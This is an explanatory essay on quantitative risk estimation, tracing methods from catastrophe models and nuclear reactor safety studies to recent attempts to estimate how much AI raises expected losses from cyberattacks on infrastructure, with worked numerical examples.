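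Thousands of events have too many combinations to work out by hand, so modellers simulate years instead. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2017) gives an example with four simulated years. The first and fourth each have one loss of 100, the second has none, and the third has losses of 500 and 300. The third year therefore counts as 500 on the curve for the largest loss in a year and as 800 on the curve for the total.

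Estimating losses from rare events takes a very large number of simulated years. If we simulate 10,000 years of our example, there is a 37% chance that the national catastrophe never occurs, and the average annual loss is then near $260 million. If it occurs twice, the average is near $460 million. A million simulated years would include about 100 such catastrophes and give a much steadier average. But simulating more years can't show whether the analyst was right to assume a 0.01% annual probability of catastrophe.

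Planning for a "100-year loss" can also leave out the rarest events. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that the modelling firm AIR Worldwide put the insurance industry's average annual loss from natural catastrophes and terrorism at $72.6 billion and its 100-year loss at $231.5 billion, about three times as much. In our example the 100-year loss is $5 billion, 14 times the average, but 72% of the average comes from the two events that are too rare to affect the 100-year loss.

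### Three questions about risk

Nuclear engineers separately developed a similar table. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each row of their table holds a scenario, its probability and its damage. Sorting the rows by increasing damage and adding up the probabilities from the bottom gives an exceedance curve, which they call a risk curve.

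The common definition of risk as probability times consequence treats a frequent small loss and a rare huge one as the same. In our table, the local disruption and the national catastrophe each contribute $100 million a year, but a country would prepare for them very differently. An expected loss should therefore be reported with the curve that shows how probability varies with the size of the loss.

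For Kaplan and Garrick, a single curve isn't enough, because the analyst is also unsure of the frequencies. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the true frequency of the national catastrophe is 0.001% a year, a 30% chance that it is 0.01%, and a 10% chance that it is 0.064%. The weighted average is still 0.01%, so the expected loss is still $360 million a year. But publishing only that figure would conceal her belief that the long-run average loss is most likely about $270 million a year and has a one in ten chance of being $900 million.

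A more serious problem is that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a row called "other" and estimating its frequency from the fact that no such event has happened yet, since otherwise it would be on the list. This is logical, but fifty years without a catastrophe barely help to tell a yearly frequency of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. If the analyst starts out thinking the two equally likely for unlisted trillion-dollar events, the "other" row adds $550 million to the expected loss, more than all three listed events together. Taking the fifty years into account lowers that only to about $540 million, so the figure depends almost entirely on her initial guess. Garrick later wrote that incompleteness was the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stood out above all others.

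### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate an event's frequency from smaller failures that engineers have seen many times, whereas a catastrophe model takes that frequency as given. A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome, such as a backup system failing, and works back to the component failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with a first failure and follows what could happen next, branching each time a safety system either works or doesn't.

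Suppose a city water plant loses grid power once every ten years on average. It has two backup generators, and each fails to start 2% of the time. They share a fuel tank, and the fuel is unusable 0.2% of the time. The fault tree for "no backup power" has one branch for both generators failing (2% × 2% = 0.04%) and one for unusable fuel (0.2%), which add up to about 0.24%.

The event tree begins with the loss of grid power. If backup power also fails, we assume a 75% chance that the grid recovers before the city's reservoir runs dry.

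| Does the backup work? | Does the grid recover in time? | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | No interruption | 0.09976 |
| No | Yes | Near miss | 0.00018 |
| No | No | City without water | 0.00006 |

The last row gives a frequency of about one event in 17,000 years. If the event costs $500 million, it adds about $30,000 a year to the expected loss. That frequency is too low to observe directly, but ordinary maintenance records could supply most of the inputs for estimating it.

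The shared fuel tank matters far more than the generators. An analyst who overlooked it would calculate a frequency of once in 100,000 years, a sixth of the correct figure. Engineers call such shared weaknesses common-cause or common-mode failures, and overlooking them is the easiest way to get an absurdly low probability from a tree. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history of reactor risk assessment, describes a contractor's estimates from the 1960s that put the yearly chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. US officials rejected the estimates and blamed much of the error on common causes.

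### What happened to the reactor studies

US officials had been trying to quantify the risk of reactor accidents since the early 1950s. According to Bartel, an early attempt at General Electric stalled partly because the statisticians and reactor engineers didn't know each other's fields. Some experts consulted for a 1957 government study refused to give any probability because doing so would imply that it could be known.

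The first full assessment was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. About 60 people worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen of MIT. They built event trees and fault trees for two reactors, using failure records for pumps, pipes and valves, along with estimates of human error. They then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather and population data in about 140,000 ways.

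The 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and estimated that most melts would do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. The annual chance per reactor was about one in a million for damage of $1 billion and about one in a billion for the worst case, $14 billion. If we read these as exceedance probabilities, the tail exponent between the last two is about 2.6, so the largest accidents added very little to the expected loss. A thin tail made physical sense, since a reactor holds a limited amount of radioactive material and the wind can carry it to only so many people. Losses from cyberattacks have no comparable physical limit short of the size of the economy.

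Raising the rarest event's probability tenfold in our event loss table takes the average annual loss from $360 million to $1.26 billion, so an error of that size would matter a great deal here. Rasmussen's team argued that errors of a factor of ten or more often don't matter for probabilities this small. That was reasonable for their purpose, because they found that other causes were about 1,000 times more likely than reactors to produce accidents of similar cost, and a tenfold error would not change which was more likely.

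In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's trees but could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. The group also judged that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. It blamed scarce data, common causes that nobody could quantify, and some questionable statistics. In response, the NRC (1979) stated that it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable, though its staff could still use the method to compare designs.

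*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on critiques by the electricity industry's research institute, disagreed with the review. It concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high. But even this paper found the study's error bars too narrow, by a factor of 13.

Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began with a small loss of cooling water, a type of accident that WASH-1400 had found to be more important than the large pipe breaks that most engineers worried about. The study's trees had therefore identified the right weakness. But they had not included the actual sequence of events, in which operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed, so the accident belonged in the "other" row.

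In 1990 the NRC published a successor, NUREG-1150, covering five plants. This time panels of specialists from laboratories, universities and industry gave probability distributions for inputs that records could not supply, such as how a containment building would hold up under pressure. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, written by contractors who worked on the study, describes this formal procedure as one of the study's major contributions. Taylor (1990) explains in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* that reviewers recommended publication, but the NRC's staff had to revise the summary chapters to better reflect the detailed results.

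The results were similar to those of WASH-1400, though the plants looked somewhat safer. The NRC's estimates of how often a core would suffer damage still ranged over a factor of 10 to 100 between the 5th and 95th percentiles, even though experts could inspect the plants and draw on decades of operation and a large research programme. Readers should probably be suspicious of any estimate for cyberattacks with a narrower range.

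### When the hazard is an adversary

WASH-1400 mostly left sabotage out of its figures. Many people had asked the team to include it, but the team found no convincing way to estimate the probability of sabotage against any target. Without estimating how often anyone would try, the team still judged that a nuclear plant would be hard to sabotage badly enough to harm many people outside it.

One difficulty is that attackers, unlike storms, look for weak points. For example, an attack might have a 20% chance of success at two of ten power plants and a 1% chance at each of the other eight. An attack on a plant chosen at random would have a 4.8% chance of success, but attackers who know which plants are weak would have a 20% chance.

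| Defences | Attackers choose at random | Attackers know the weak plants |
|---|---|---|
| No improvements | 4.8% | 20% |
| One weak plant fixed | 2.9% | 20% |
| Both weak plants fixed | 1% | 1% |

In a model with random attacks, the first repair looks worthwhile because it cuts the chance of success by two-fifths. Against informed attackers, the first repair achieves nothing because they move to the other weak plant, and nearly all the benefit comes from the second repair. An analyst who models attacks as random events, like storms, can therefore misjudge both the size of the risk and the value of each defence.

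Attackers can also make several things fail at once. The water plant's low accident frequency came from multiplying the chance of a grid failure by the chance of a backup failure and the chance of a slow recovery. Someone who wants to cut off the water will try to bring about all three together, so the multiplication no longer applies. If there is one serious attempt per century, with a 5% chance of success, the probability that an attack cuts off the city's water is 0.05% a year. That is more than eight times the accidental frequency, even though serious attempts are ten times rarer than grid failures.

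Shared causes also affect how losses combine across regions. Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals Combining Loss Metrics* warns insurers that they can't simply add up each region's loss at a given exceedance probability. If two distant regions each have a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion storm, both will be hit in the same year only about once in 10,000 years, so the combined 100-year loss is still $10 billion. But if both regions use the same control software, one attack might hit them together, and the 100-year loss could be $20 billion. The average annual loss is $200 million in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

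The frequency of attacks is the hardest part to estimate. It depends on wars, sanctions, the fear of retaliation and the price of the necessary skills, any of which can change within a year. Earthquake frequency is easier to estimate because geologists can measure the strain on a fault and date its past earthquakes, and the fault doesn't respond to what they publish. Attacks also influence one another. One very damaging attack could encourage imitators or lead governments to crack down, and it is hard to know in advance which effect would be larger. A standard actuarial model described by Homer and Li leaves this out because it treats the number of events in a year as independent of their sizes.

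### How insurers put probabilities on cyber scenarios

Insurers have to set prices and hold capital, so they can't leave attacks out of their estimates. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost*, produced with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies in 2023, estimates the damage from a cyberattack on a major payments system. This isn't an attack on physical infrastructure, but it is a useful example because Lloyd's attaches a probability to the loss. The cyberattack is one of nine disaster scenarios that Lloyd's modelled at three levels of severity, measuring losses in world GDP over five years.

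The least severe of the three versions of the attack would cost $2.3 trillion and has a 1 in 30 chance of happening each year. The most severe would cost $16 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The weighted average cost of the three is $3.5 trillion. The expected loss is $140 billion a year, which implies a 4% yearly chance that some version of the attack happens. If the three versions are separate outcomes, the least severe contributes more than half of the expected loss, about $77 billion, because its probability is fairly high, while the most severe contributes only $16 billion.

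That probability is difficult to defend. It is more than thirty times the 0.1% that Halstead and Righetti's median superforecaster gave to trillion-dollar damage from computer worms in 2026. The two figures needn't match, because they cover different attacks and five years of lost output is a broad measure of loss. But Lloyd's also explains that most payments companies run their own software and share few dependencies, so an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to spread through the whole system. Such an attack seems unlikely to happen about three times a century, as the probability implies.

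Lloyd's based the severity and probability on past events and a wide review of publications, not on thousands of simulations like those used for hurricanes. It warns that there are few precedents and that the threat will change. Lloyd's modelled only the losses in detail, taking account of each country's online commerce and financial sector, for example. The estimated losses are $1.1 trillion for the United States, $470 billion for China and $200 billion for Japan. *Business Blackout* also covers the outage in detail but its return period only briefly. Lloyd's *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn* describes an earlier scenario that also relied on expert knowledge because data were lacking.

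Shared causes are easier to include. Lloyd's uses what it calls an aggregating model for the payments attack, in which one event affects every country at once and the global loss is the sum of the national losses. Its separate volcano model doesn't assume several major eruptions at the same time. Neither model includes attackers who adapt, since the 1 in 30 stays the same however well the payments companies defend themselves.

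An insurer's event loss table would contain much smaller sums than these. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023) put worldwide cyber insurance premiums at about $9.2 billion in 2022, and Lloyd's expected insurance to cover only a small part of the economic loss.

### The case for estimating attack frequencies anyway

Kaplan and Garrick's distinction between probability and frequency offers one reply to these objections. They define frequency as how often something happens in repeated trials, and probability as a degree of confidence, which someone can have even about an event that will happen once or never. They explain a probability of 0.632 as the confidence you would have of drawing a number no higher than 632 from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. An analyst who gives an attack a 0.01% chance is as confident that it will happen as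 she would be of drawing the one marked coupon from a basket of 10,000. Her estimate makes sense even if no physical law fixes how often such attacks happen.

This shows that a probability for an attack is meaningful, but it doesn't make that probability easier to estimate. Kaplan and Garrick also hold that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same probability. In practice they often don't, as the lasting gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament showed.

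Leaving attacks out of the table has the same effect on the expected loss as giving them a probability of zero. Courts have sometimes allowed regulators to do this. A US court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not act arbitrarily when it refused to consider the risk of sabotage at a nuclear plant, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*. A nuclear regulator that omits sabotage still has a useful estimate of accidents, but omitting attacks from an estimate of losses from AI-enabled attacks would leave nothing to estimate.

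Analysts can also build the attacker's choice into the model instead of treating it as chance. Suppose intelligence specialists think there is a 70% chance that attackers know which of the ten power plants are weak. An attack then has a 15.4% chance of success before any repairs, 14.9% after one and 1% after both. The model now correctly shows that a single repair barely reduces the risk. The specialists still have to judge what attackers know, but they can investigate that.

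A more modest defence of trees, suggested by the NRC's decision to keep using them for comparisons, is that they can rank options even when their totals are unreliable. For example, giving each of the water plant's generators its own fuel tank would cut the frequency of an accidental loss of water by about four-fifths, however often the grid fails. The committee that reviewed NUREG-1150 under Herbert Kouts said that Swedish and German reactor designs changed in response to risk studies like WASH-1400. Choosing such changes doesn't require an exact accident rate. For attacks, though, a ranking is reliable only if attackers can't easily switch to another target.

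When calculating expected loss, it helps to estimate the number of attempts separately from what happens after one begins. Engineers can study the water plant and estimate that an attempt has a 5% chance of success, which may stay valid for years. The estimate of attempts needs a date and frequent revision. If attempts rise from one per century to one per decade, the yearly chance that an attack cuts off the city's water goes from 0.05% to 0.5%, although nothing at the plant has changed. Murray and colleagues separate the two in their models of AI-enabled attacks, where experts estimate the number of attackers and how many attempts each one makes in a year.

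## Breaking an AI-enabled attack into factors

An analyst who has estimated attempts and their consequences separately can multiply them to get an expected loss:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × loss per success.

To find the AI uplift, she fills in the formula twice, once for attackers without the AI capability and once for attackers with it. Here is an invented example for attacks on electricity utilities.

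| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that attempt attacks | 4 | 6 | ×1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.5 | 1 | ×2 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | ×1.6 |
| Loss per success | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | ×1.2 |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $576 million | ×5.8 |

No factor more than doubles, but the expected loss rises almost sixfold. This ratio is more reliable than the dollar figures because errors that affect both columns in the same proportion cancel out. If a successful attack costs ten times more than estimated in both cases, the expected loss still rises 5.8-fold, but the uplift goes from $476 million to about $4.8 billion a year.

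### SaferAI's nine models

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published nine models that use this formula. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built them in six steps:

1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios, each with one kind of attacker, target and attack.
2. Split each scenario into the four factors, and the chance of success into stages.
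3. Estimate every factor for attackers who get little or no help from AI, using incident records and a specialist's review.
4. Choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI, to go with each factor.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that reached a given level on the benchmark.
6. Draw values from the experts' ranges many times, multiply them, and collect the results into a distribution of yearly losses.

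In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues list attackers, targets and attacks that could be combined into 560 scenarios. They kept nine, choosing those that were realistic, had often happened before, or seemed likely to become easier with AI. Only two of the nine concern infrastructure.

| Scenario | Attackers | Infrastructure? | Expected loss with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | One amateur | No | Higher (largest rise) |
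| Data theft and extortion | One to three people | No | Higher |
| Sale of stolen access | One to three people | No | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | About ten professionals | No | Higher |
| Ransomware, small company | About ten professionals | No | Higher |
| Ransomware, large company | About ten professionals | No | Lower |
| Disruption of a mid-size electricity utility | Leading state-level teams | Yes | Higher |
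| Disruption of a major electricity utility | Leading state-level teams | Yes | Higher |
| Espionage at a weapons maker | A top state unit | No | Lower |

In the larger infrastructure scenario, about a million customers lose power. Van der Merwe's scenario implies a loss of $143 per person per day. At that rate, a week-long outage would cost about $2.5 billion if each customer represents 2.5 people. This is far below the $100 billion and $1 trillion losses that can dominate an expected loss, so these two models cover only part of the risk to infrastructure.

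The paper's worked example is ransomware against small companies. Without AI, the most likely values are 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success and a loss of about $0.8 million per success, which multiply to $102 million a year. The 6.4% is the product of the success rates of nine stages, such as 60% for initial access and 50% for execution. Each stage succeeds at least half the time, but most attacks fail because they must get through all nine.

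The researchers could compare this example with real payments. Their figures imply about $2.1 million in ransoms per group, or roughly $600 million a year across all the groups they think are active. That is not far from the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024. An analyst can't make this comparison for the two utility scenarios, because too few such attacks have succeeded.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

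Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, each with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each factor, experts looked at a task and imagined an AI system that could reliably solve it but no harder ones. They then estimated the factor for attackers using that system.

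The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine joined a two-round study that followed the IDEA protocol. The study covered only the ransomware scenario for small companies. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses with ranges, because there were ten factors and five tasks per benchmark. Superforecasters led the discussion between the rounds, but one expert still gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

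Placing a real AI system on this scale requires another approximation, because systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them. The Cybench level came from a model that solved 55% of the tasks it attempted. Both results date from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since.

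A Bayesian network connects the benchmark scores to the yearly loss. The network is a diagram of which quantities depend on which, with a probability distribution for each. The scores are at the top, the factors are below them, and the loss is at the bottom. Each stage's probability is the chance that it succeeds if the previous stage did, so the analyst can multiply the probabilities along the chain, much as in an event tree. If attackers can try two independent routes through a stage, with chances of 30% and 20%, the stage succeeds 44% of the time, because both routes fail 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the time.

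An earlier pilot shows how much a probability estimated from benchmark results depends on who estimates it. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about a single stage of an attack, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malicious software. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI and worked through five Cybench tasks, with 15 minutes for each, including discussion. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to complete these tasks. Seven experts answered every question, and the team excluded two people's answers because they had misread a question.

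The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the AI of early 2025 and at 40–65% with AI that could solve all of Cybench. The second range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI system that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real operations are messier than puzzles. Trials that measure how much AI helps people with realistic tasks might settle this disagreement, though testing AI on more puzzles would not, as Murray and colleagues point out.

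If nothing else changes, raising the probability of success from 25% to 65% multiplies the expected loss by 2.6, and raising it to 100% would only quadruple the loss. The number of attackers and the loss per successful attack have no comparable upper limit. In the later nine-expert study, experts disagreed most about these kinds of factors.

### How much uplift the models show

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios. Murray and colleagues divided the uplift among the factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's change. In the utility example at the start of this section, attempts per group double, and ln 2 is 40% of ln 5.76, so attempts account for 40% of the uplift.

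The estimators thought that the AI of the time could not give much help with the hardest technical work of attacking the major utility, but that a system able to solve every task probably could. In their estimates, as AI improved, the number of attackers rose more for the major utility than for the mid-size one, while the number of successful attacks rose less. AI may therefore lead more groups to attack large targets before it makes them much more likely to succeed.

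These infrastructure results come from a language model. Human experts estimated uplift only for ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five security specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the scenario that both the experts and the model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates of total uplift were much larger than the model's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

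The results for the two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce the loss are also suspect. The simulated specialists argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the apparent reduction arose because the specialists gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline's, which removed some of the highest values and lowered the mean.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The uncertainty grew with AI capability in nearly every scenario, and no single factor accounted for most of it. They also hold defences fixed in their models because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

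### Language models as panel members

A panel of nine people takes weeks or months to complete one scenario, so there is a strong incentive to replace the panel with language models. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested this in *Scalable Delphi* with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model simulated a whole Delphi panel of five security specialists and a mediator.

The true chance that an attack succeeds is unknown, so the researchers first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a security benchmark and asked the panels to predict it from the other scores and a description of the system. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.87 and 0.95. On Cybench, the correlation fell to around zero or below when the researchers removed the names and descriptions, so the panels were using that information and not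 just guessing from the pattern of scores.

They then repeated the malware pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more worried human group by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from the more sceptical group by at least 11.6, which makes its closeness to the worried group less reassuring. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either group, whereas SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower estimates of quantities than humans did, so there is no simple correction for language models' bias.

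When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialist personas with five identical superforecaster personas, the averages moved by only 2 to 3 points. Five personas of one model are probably closer to one expert asked five times than to five experts. This is a serious weakness when estimating an expected loss, which can depend on one dissenting expert. The comparison with humans also covered only probabilities between about 25% and 80%, so it did not test whether a model can tell 0.1% from 0.01%.

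### Why multiplying medians gives too low a figure

Suppose an analyst is unsure of all four factors. Her 90% interval for each factor runs from a tenth of her median to ten times her median, and her uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that the factor's logarithm follows a bell curve. If she multiplies the four medians to estimate the expected loss, her figure will be about 50 times too low.

A 90% interval on a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so the standard deviation of each logarithm is

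σ = ln 10 / 1.645 ≈ 1.40.

The mean of a lognormal factor is its median times e^(σ²/2), which is 2.66 here. If the four factors are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means. Multiplying the medians instead gives the median of the product, which is smaller than the mean by a factor of 2.66⁴, or about 50.

With the medians in the no-AI column of the utility example, the expected loss has a median of $100 million a year and a mean of about $5 billion. The true combination of factors has only an 8% chance of giving an expected loss above the mean, but the highest 1% of combinations account for 68% of the mean. A simulation therefore needs a great many draws, as a catastrophe model does.

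The chance of success can't exceed 100%, which reduces the error a little. With a median of 5%, the lognormal distribution exceeds 100% in 1.6% of cases, and counting those as 100% lowers the multiple from 50 to 45. With the same cap, the multiple is 32 if the median is 20%, and 21 if it is 50%. The other three factors have no such limit and contribute a multiple of almost 19 by themselves.

Correlation between the factors can matter far more than the cap. AI that makes attacks more likely to succeed may also attract more attackers, so an analyst who has underestimated one factor has probably underestimated the other. But a wave of attacks could also prompt better defences. The next table omits the cap, and its correlations are between the factors' logarithms.

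| Relationship between the factors | Mean ÷ product of medians |
|---|---|
| All independent | 50 |
| Number of attackers and chance of success, correlation of 0.5 | 134 |
| Number of attackers and chance of success, correlation of −0.5 | 19 |
| Every pair, correlation of 0.25 | About 950 |

An expert might not notice a correlation as weak as 0.25 in her own thinking, but a correlation of that size between every pair of factors raises the mean nineteenfold.

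Murray and colleagues avoid the basic error by simulating the whole distribution. They ask for most likely values, and when ranges are lopsided, multiplying these gives an even worse estimate of the expected loss than multiplying medians. Their $102 million figure for ransomware is a product of most likely values, and they present it as a simple multiplication. To estimate the mean of a range, they add the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then divide by six. Applying this formula to the numbers of groups and attempts and to the costs, with their 5% and 95% values as the lowest and highest, raises the total to about $180 million. The error is smaller than in the lognormal example because the ranges are much narrower.

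The method also draws all the factors in each simulated case from the same expert, which preserves some correlation. For example, if there are four factors and one expert puts each at 10 while another puts each at 1, the average of their products is about 5,000. Averaging each factor before multiplying would give only about 900. However, the method treats the uncertainties within one expert's answers as independent.

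Simulation can't account for losses that the experts left out of their ranges. Suppose that 98.9% of successful attacks on a utility cost $100 million, 1% cost $10 billion and 0.1% cost $1 trillion. The mean is about $1.2 billion, but an expert who pictures a typical success will say $100 million, and a range from $50 million to $500 million would seem wide to them. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not the full spread of outcomes. They expect this to understate the risk when losses have a fat tail, and recommend modelling the tail separately.

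### Asking about the damage directly

A more basic objection is that changing one factor can change the others. If AI triples the chance of success in the utility example from 5% to 15% and the other factors stay the same, the expected loss rises from $100 million to $300 million. But if the higher success rate also doubles the number of groups attempting attacks, the expected loss is $600 million. If utilities then improve their defences until only 6% of attempts succeed, it falls to $240 million.

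Critics therefore suggest describing the AI system in detail to experts and asking them to estimate the yearly damage, as Halstead and Righetti did for worms with hypothetical capabilities. Experts can then consider profits, defences and government intervention without estimating each one separately. The critics also distrust the agreement that narrow questions tend to produce. If experts agree on every factor but not on the total, they must disagree with the formula, and readers can't see that disagreement in a study that reports only the product of the factors.

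The modelers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who give a single total may have different attacks in mind. Some older research on elicitation also found that breaking a question up improved the answers, though this finding may not apply to attackers. Statistical tools could link the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, which might add more error than it removes. The modelers would like to collect estimates of both the factors and the total, and use the totals to correct the models.

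Even when the questions are narrow, experts may imagine different methods for each stage, as Murray and colleagues note, and the combined answer may then describe an attack that couldn't happen. Splitting an attack into factors also forces the analyst to list the routes to success, and she will miss some that an experienced specialist would have allowed for in a single overall judgment.

As a rough test, splitting is worthwhile only if the analyst can estimate each factor more precisely than an expert could estimate the damage directly. If four factors are each uncertain by a factor of ten and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, but the product is still uncertain by a factor of 100. An expert who can estimate the damage directly to within a factor of ten would do better. To match her, the analyst would need to know each factor to within a factor of about 3.2. That may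 be possible for the number of capable groups or the repair costs of a known utility, but it is unlikely for the cost of an unprecedented blackout.

Splitting more clearly helps reviewers find mistakes. Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. A reviewer who saw only the total would have had little chance of finding the changes. The factors also show where a safeguard would act. If AI companies could keep the capability from half the groups in the utility example, and the formula's other assumptions held, the expected loss with AI would fall from $576 million to $338 million.

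For infrastructure, it makes sense to use the factors to estimate how often attacks succeed and to compare safeguards, but to ask experts directly about the largest losses. If the two methods give very different totals, the analyst should, before averaging them, ask the experts which attack, response or dependency the formula leaves out.

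## What surveys of AI-enabled attacks have found

In their worm study, Halstead and Righetti estimated in two ways how much a new AI capability would add to the expected yearly loss. When they multiplied separate factors, the increase was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. When they asked people directly about the yearly damage, it was about $23 billion by the superforecasters' medians and $52 billion by the experts'.

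The worms in the study wipe, lock or corrupt data on large numbers of computers. Halstead and Righetti left out physical damage, which they consider very hard to cause through computers, so their dollar figures don't apply to blackouts or cuts in the water supply. The study is still useful because it gives probabilities for different ranges of losses, up to $10 trillion, whereas many forecasts about infrastructure give only the chance of passing a single threshold.

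### The panel and the AI condition

Halstead and Righetti, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 each. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts on cybersecurity and AI answered in July and August 2025, although two of the experts completed only a shorter version of the survey. Thirteen superforecasters but only four experts answered the second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026.

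The researchers surveyed experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on earlier drafts of the study. Before answering, the experts received a 16-page summary of the evidence that left out the researchers' own probabilities. They could not discuss their answers with one another and then revise them, as a Delphi panel would, so the results could reflect a misreading that discussion might have caught. There were also so few experts that a single changed answer could move the median.

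Respondents considered two versions of 2026. In the baseline, AI improves no further. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 finds that, with the best AI models, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers can build the most difficult component of a fast-spreading worm in three months of working alone. By default, respondents had to assume that AI companies release these models without safeguards and with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The estimated uplift therefore applies to an unusually permissive release.

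Halstead and Righetti also asked how much two safeguards would help. One was to keep the models private and train them to refuse dangerous requests. The other was to give selected defenders a four-month head start. The median expert and median superforecaster thought both would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

### What past worms cost

The natural comparison is with WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 worms that may have been the most costly cyberattacks ever. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies the worm hit directly and $7.3 billion of lost revenue further down their supply chains. The total of $9.1 billion is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

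That figure could be too high, because competitors probably made some of the lost sales. It could also be too low, because it excludes Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. A cruder estimate, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost GDP, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion.

WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers. If each infection cost about $17,000, as NotPetya's did, the total was about $4 billion. Halstead and Righetti treat this as an upper limit, because WannaCry did less damage to each computer. Scaling up from the costs to England's National Health Service gives around $1 billion. Estimates for earlier worms vary much more, ranging from $500 million to $30 billion for one worm at a single congressional hearing in 2003.

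Two worms each caused at least $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025, which corresponds to a chance of about 13% a year of a worm that damaging. Together they cost about $11 billion, an average of $650 million a year, which Halstead and Righetti describe as on the order of $1 billion.

The WannaCry and NotPetya worms could have done far more damage. A researcher halted WannaCry after about seven hours, and NotPetya's makers aimed it mainly at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti compare several estimates of the worst case.

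| Assumption | Worldwide loss |
|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for 13 more hours at its early rate | $3.9 trillion |
| NotPetya costs the world the same share of GDP as Ukraine | $408 billion |
| NotPetya destroys the same share of computers everywhere | $25 billion |
| Lloyd's scenarios for a similar worm, published in 2019 | $85–193 billion |

They think the two highest figures are too high. Defenders would disconnect and repair their systems as a worm spread, and a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest would do less further damage. Security has also improved since 2017. They therefore use about $150 billion as a rough upper limit on what such a worm could cost today.

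### Who would attack

For their risk model, Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes, from about a million hobbyists to about five leading states. They multiply the chance that a class is able to launch a major worm by the chance that at least one of its members would be willing to. If pᵢ is the result for class i, the chance of at least one attack in the year is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

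Multiplying this by the damage gives the expected loss from the first major attack of the year. The model excludes later attacks because the first one might lead to better defences or encourage imitators.

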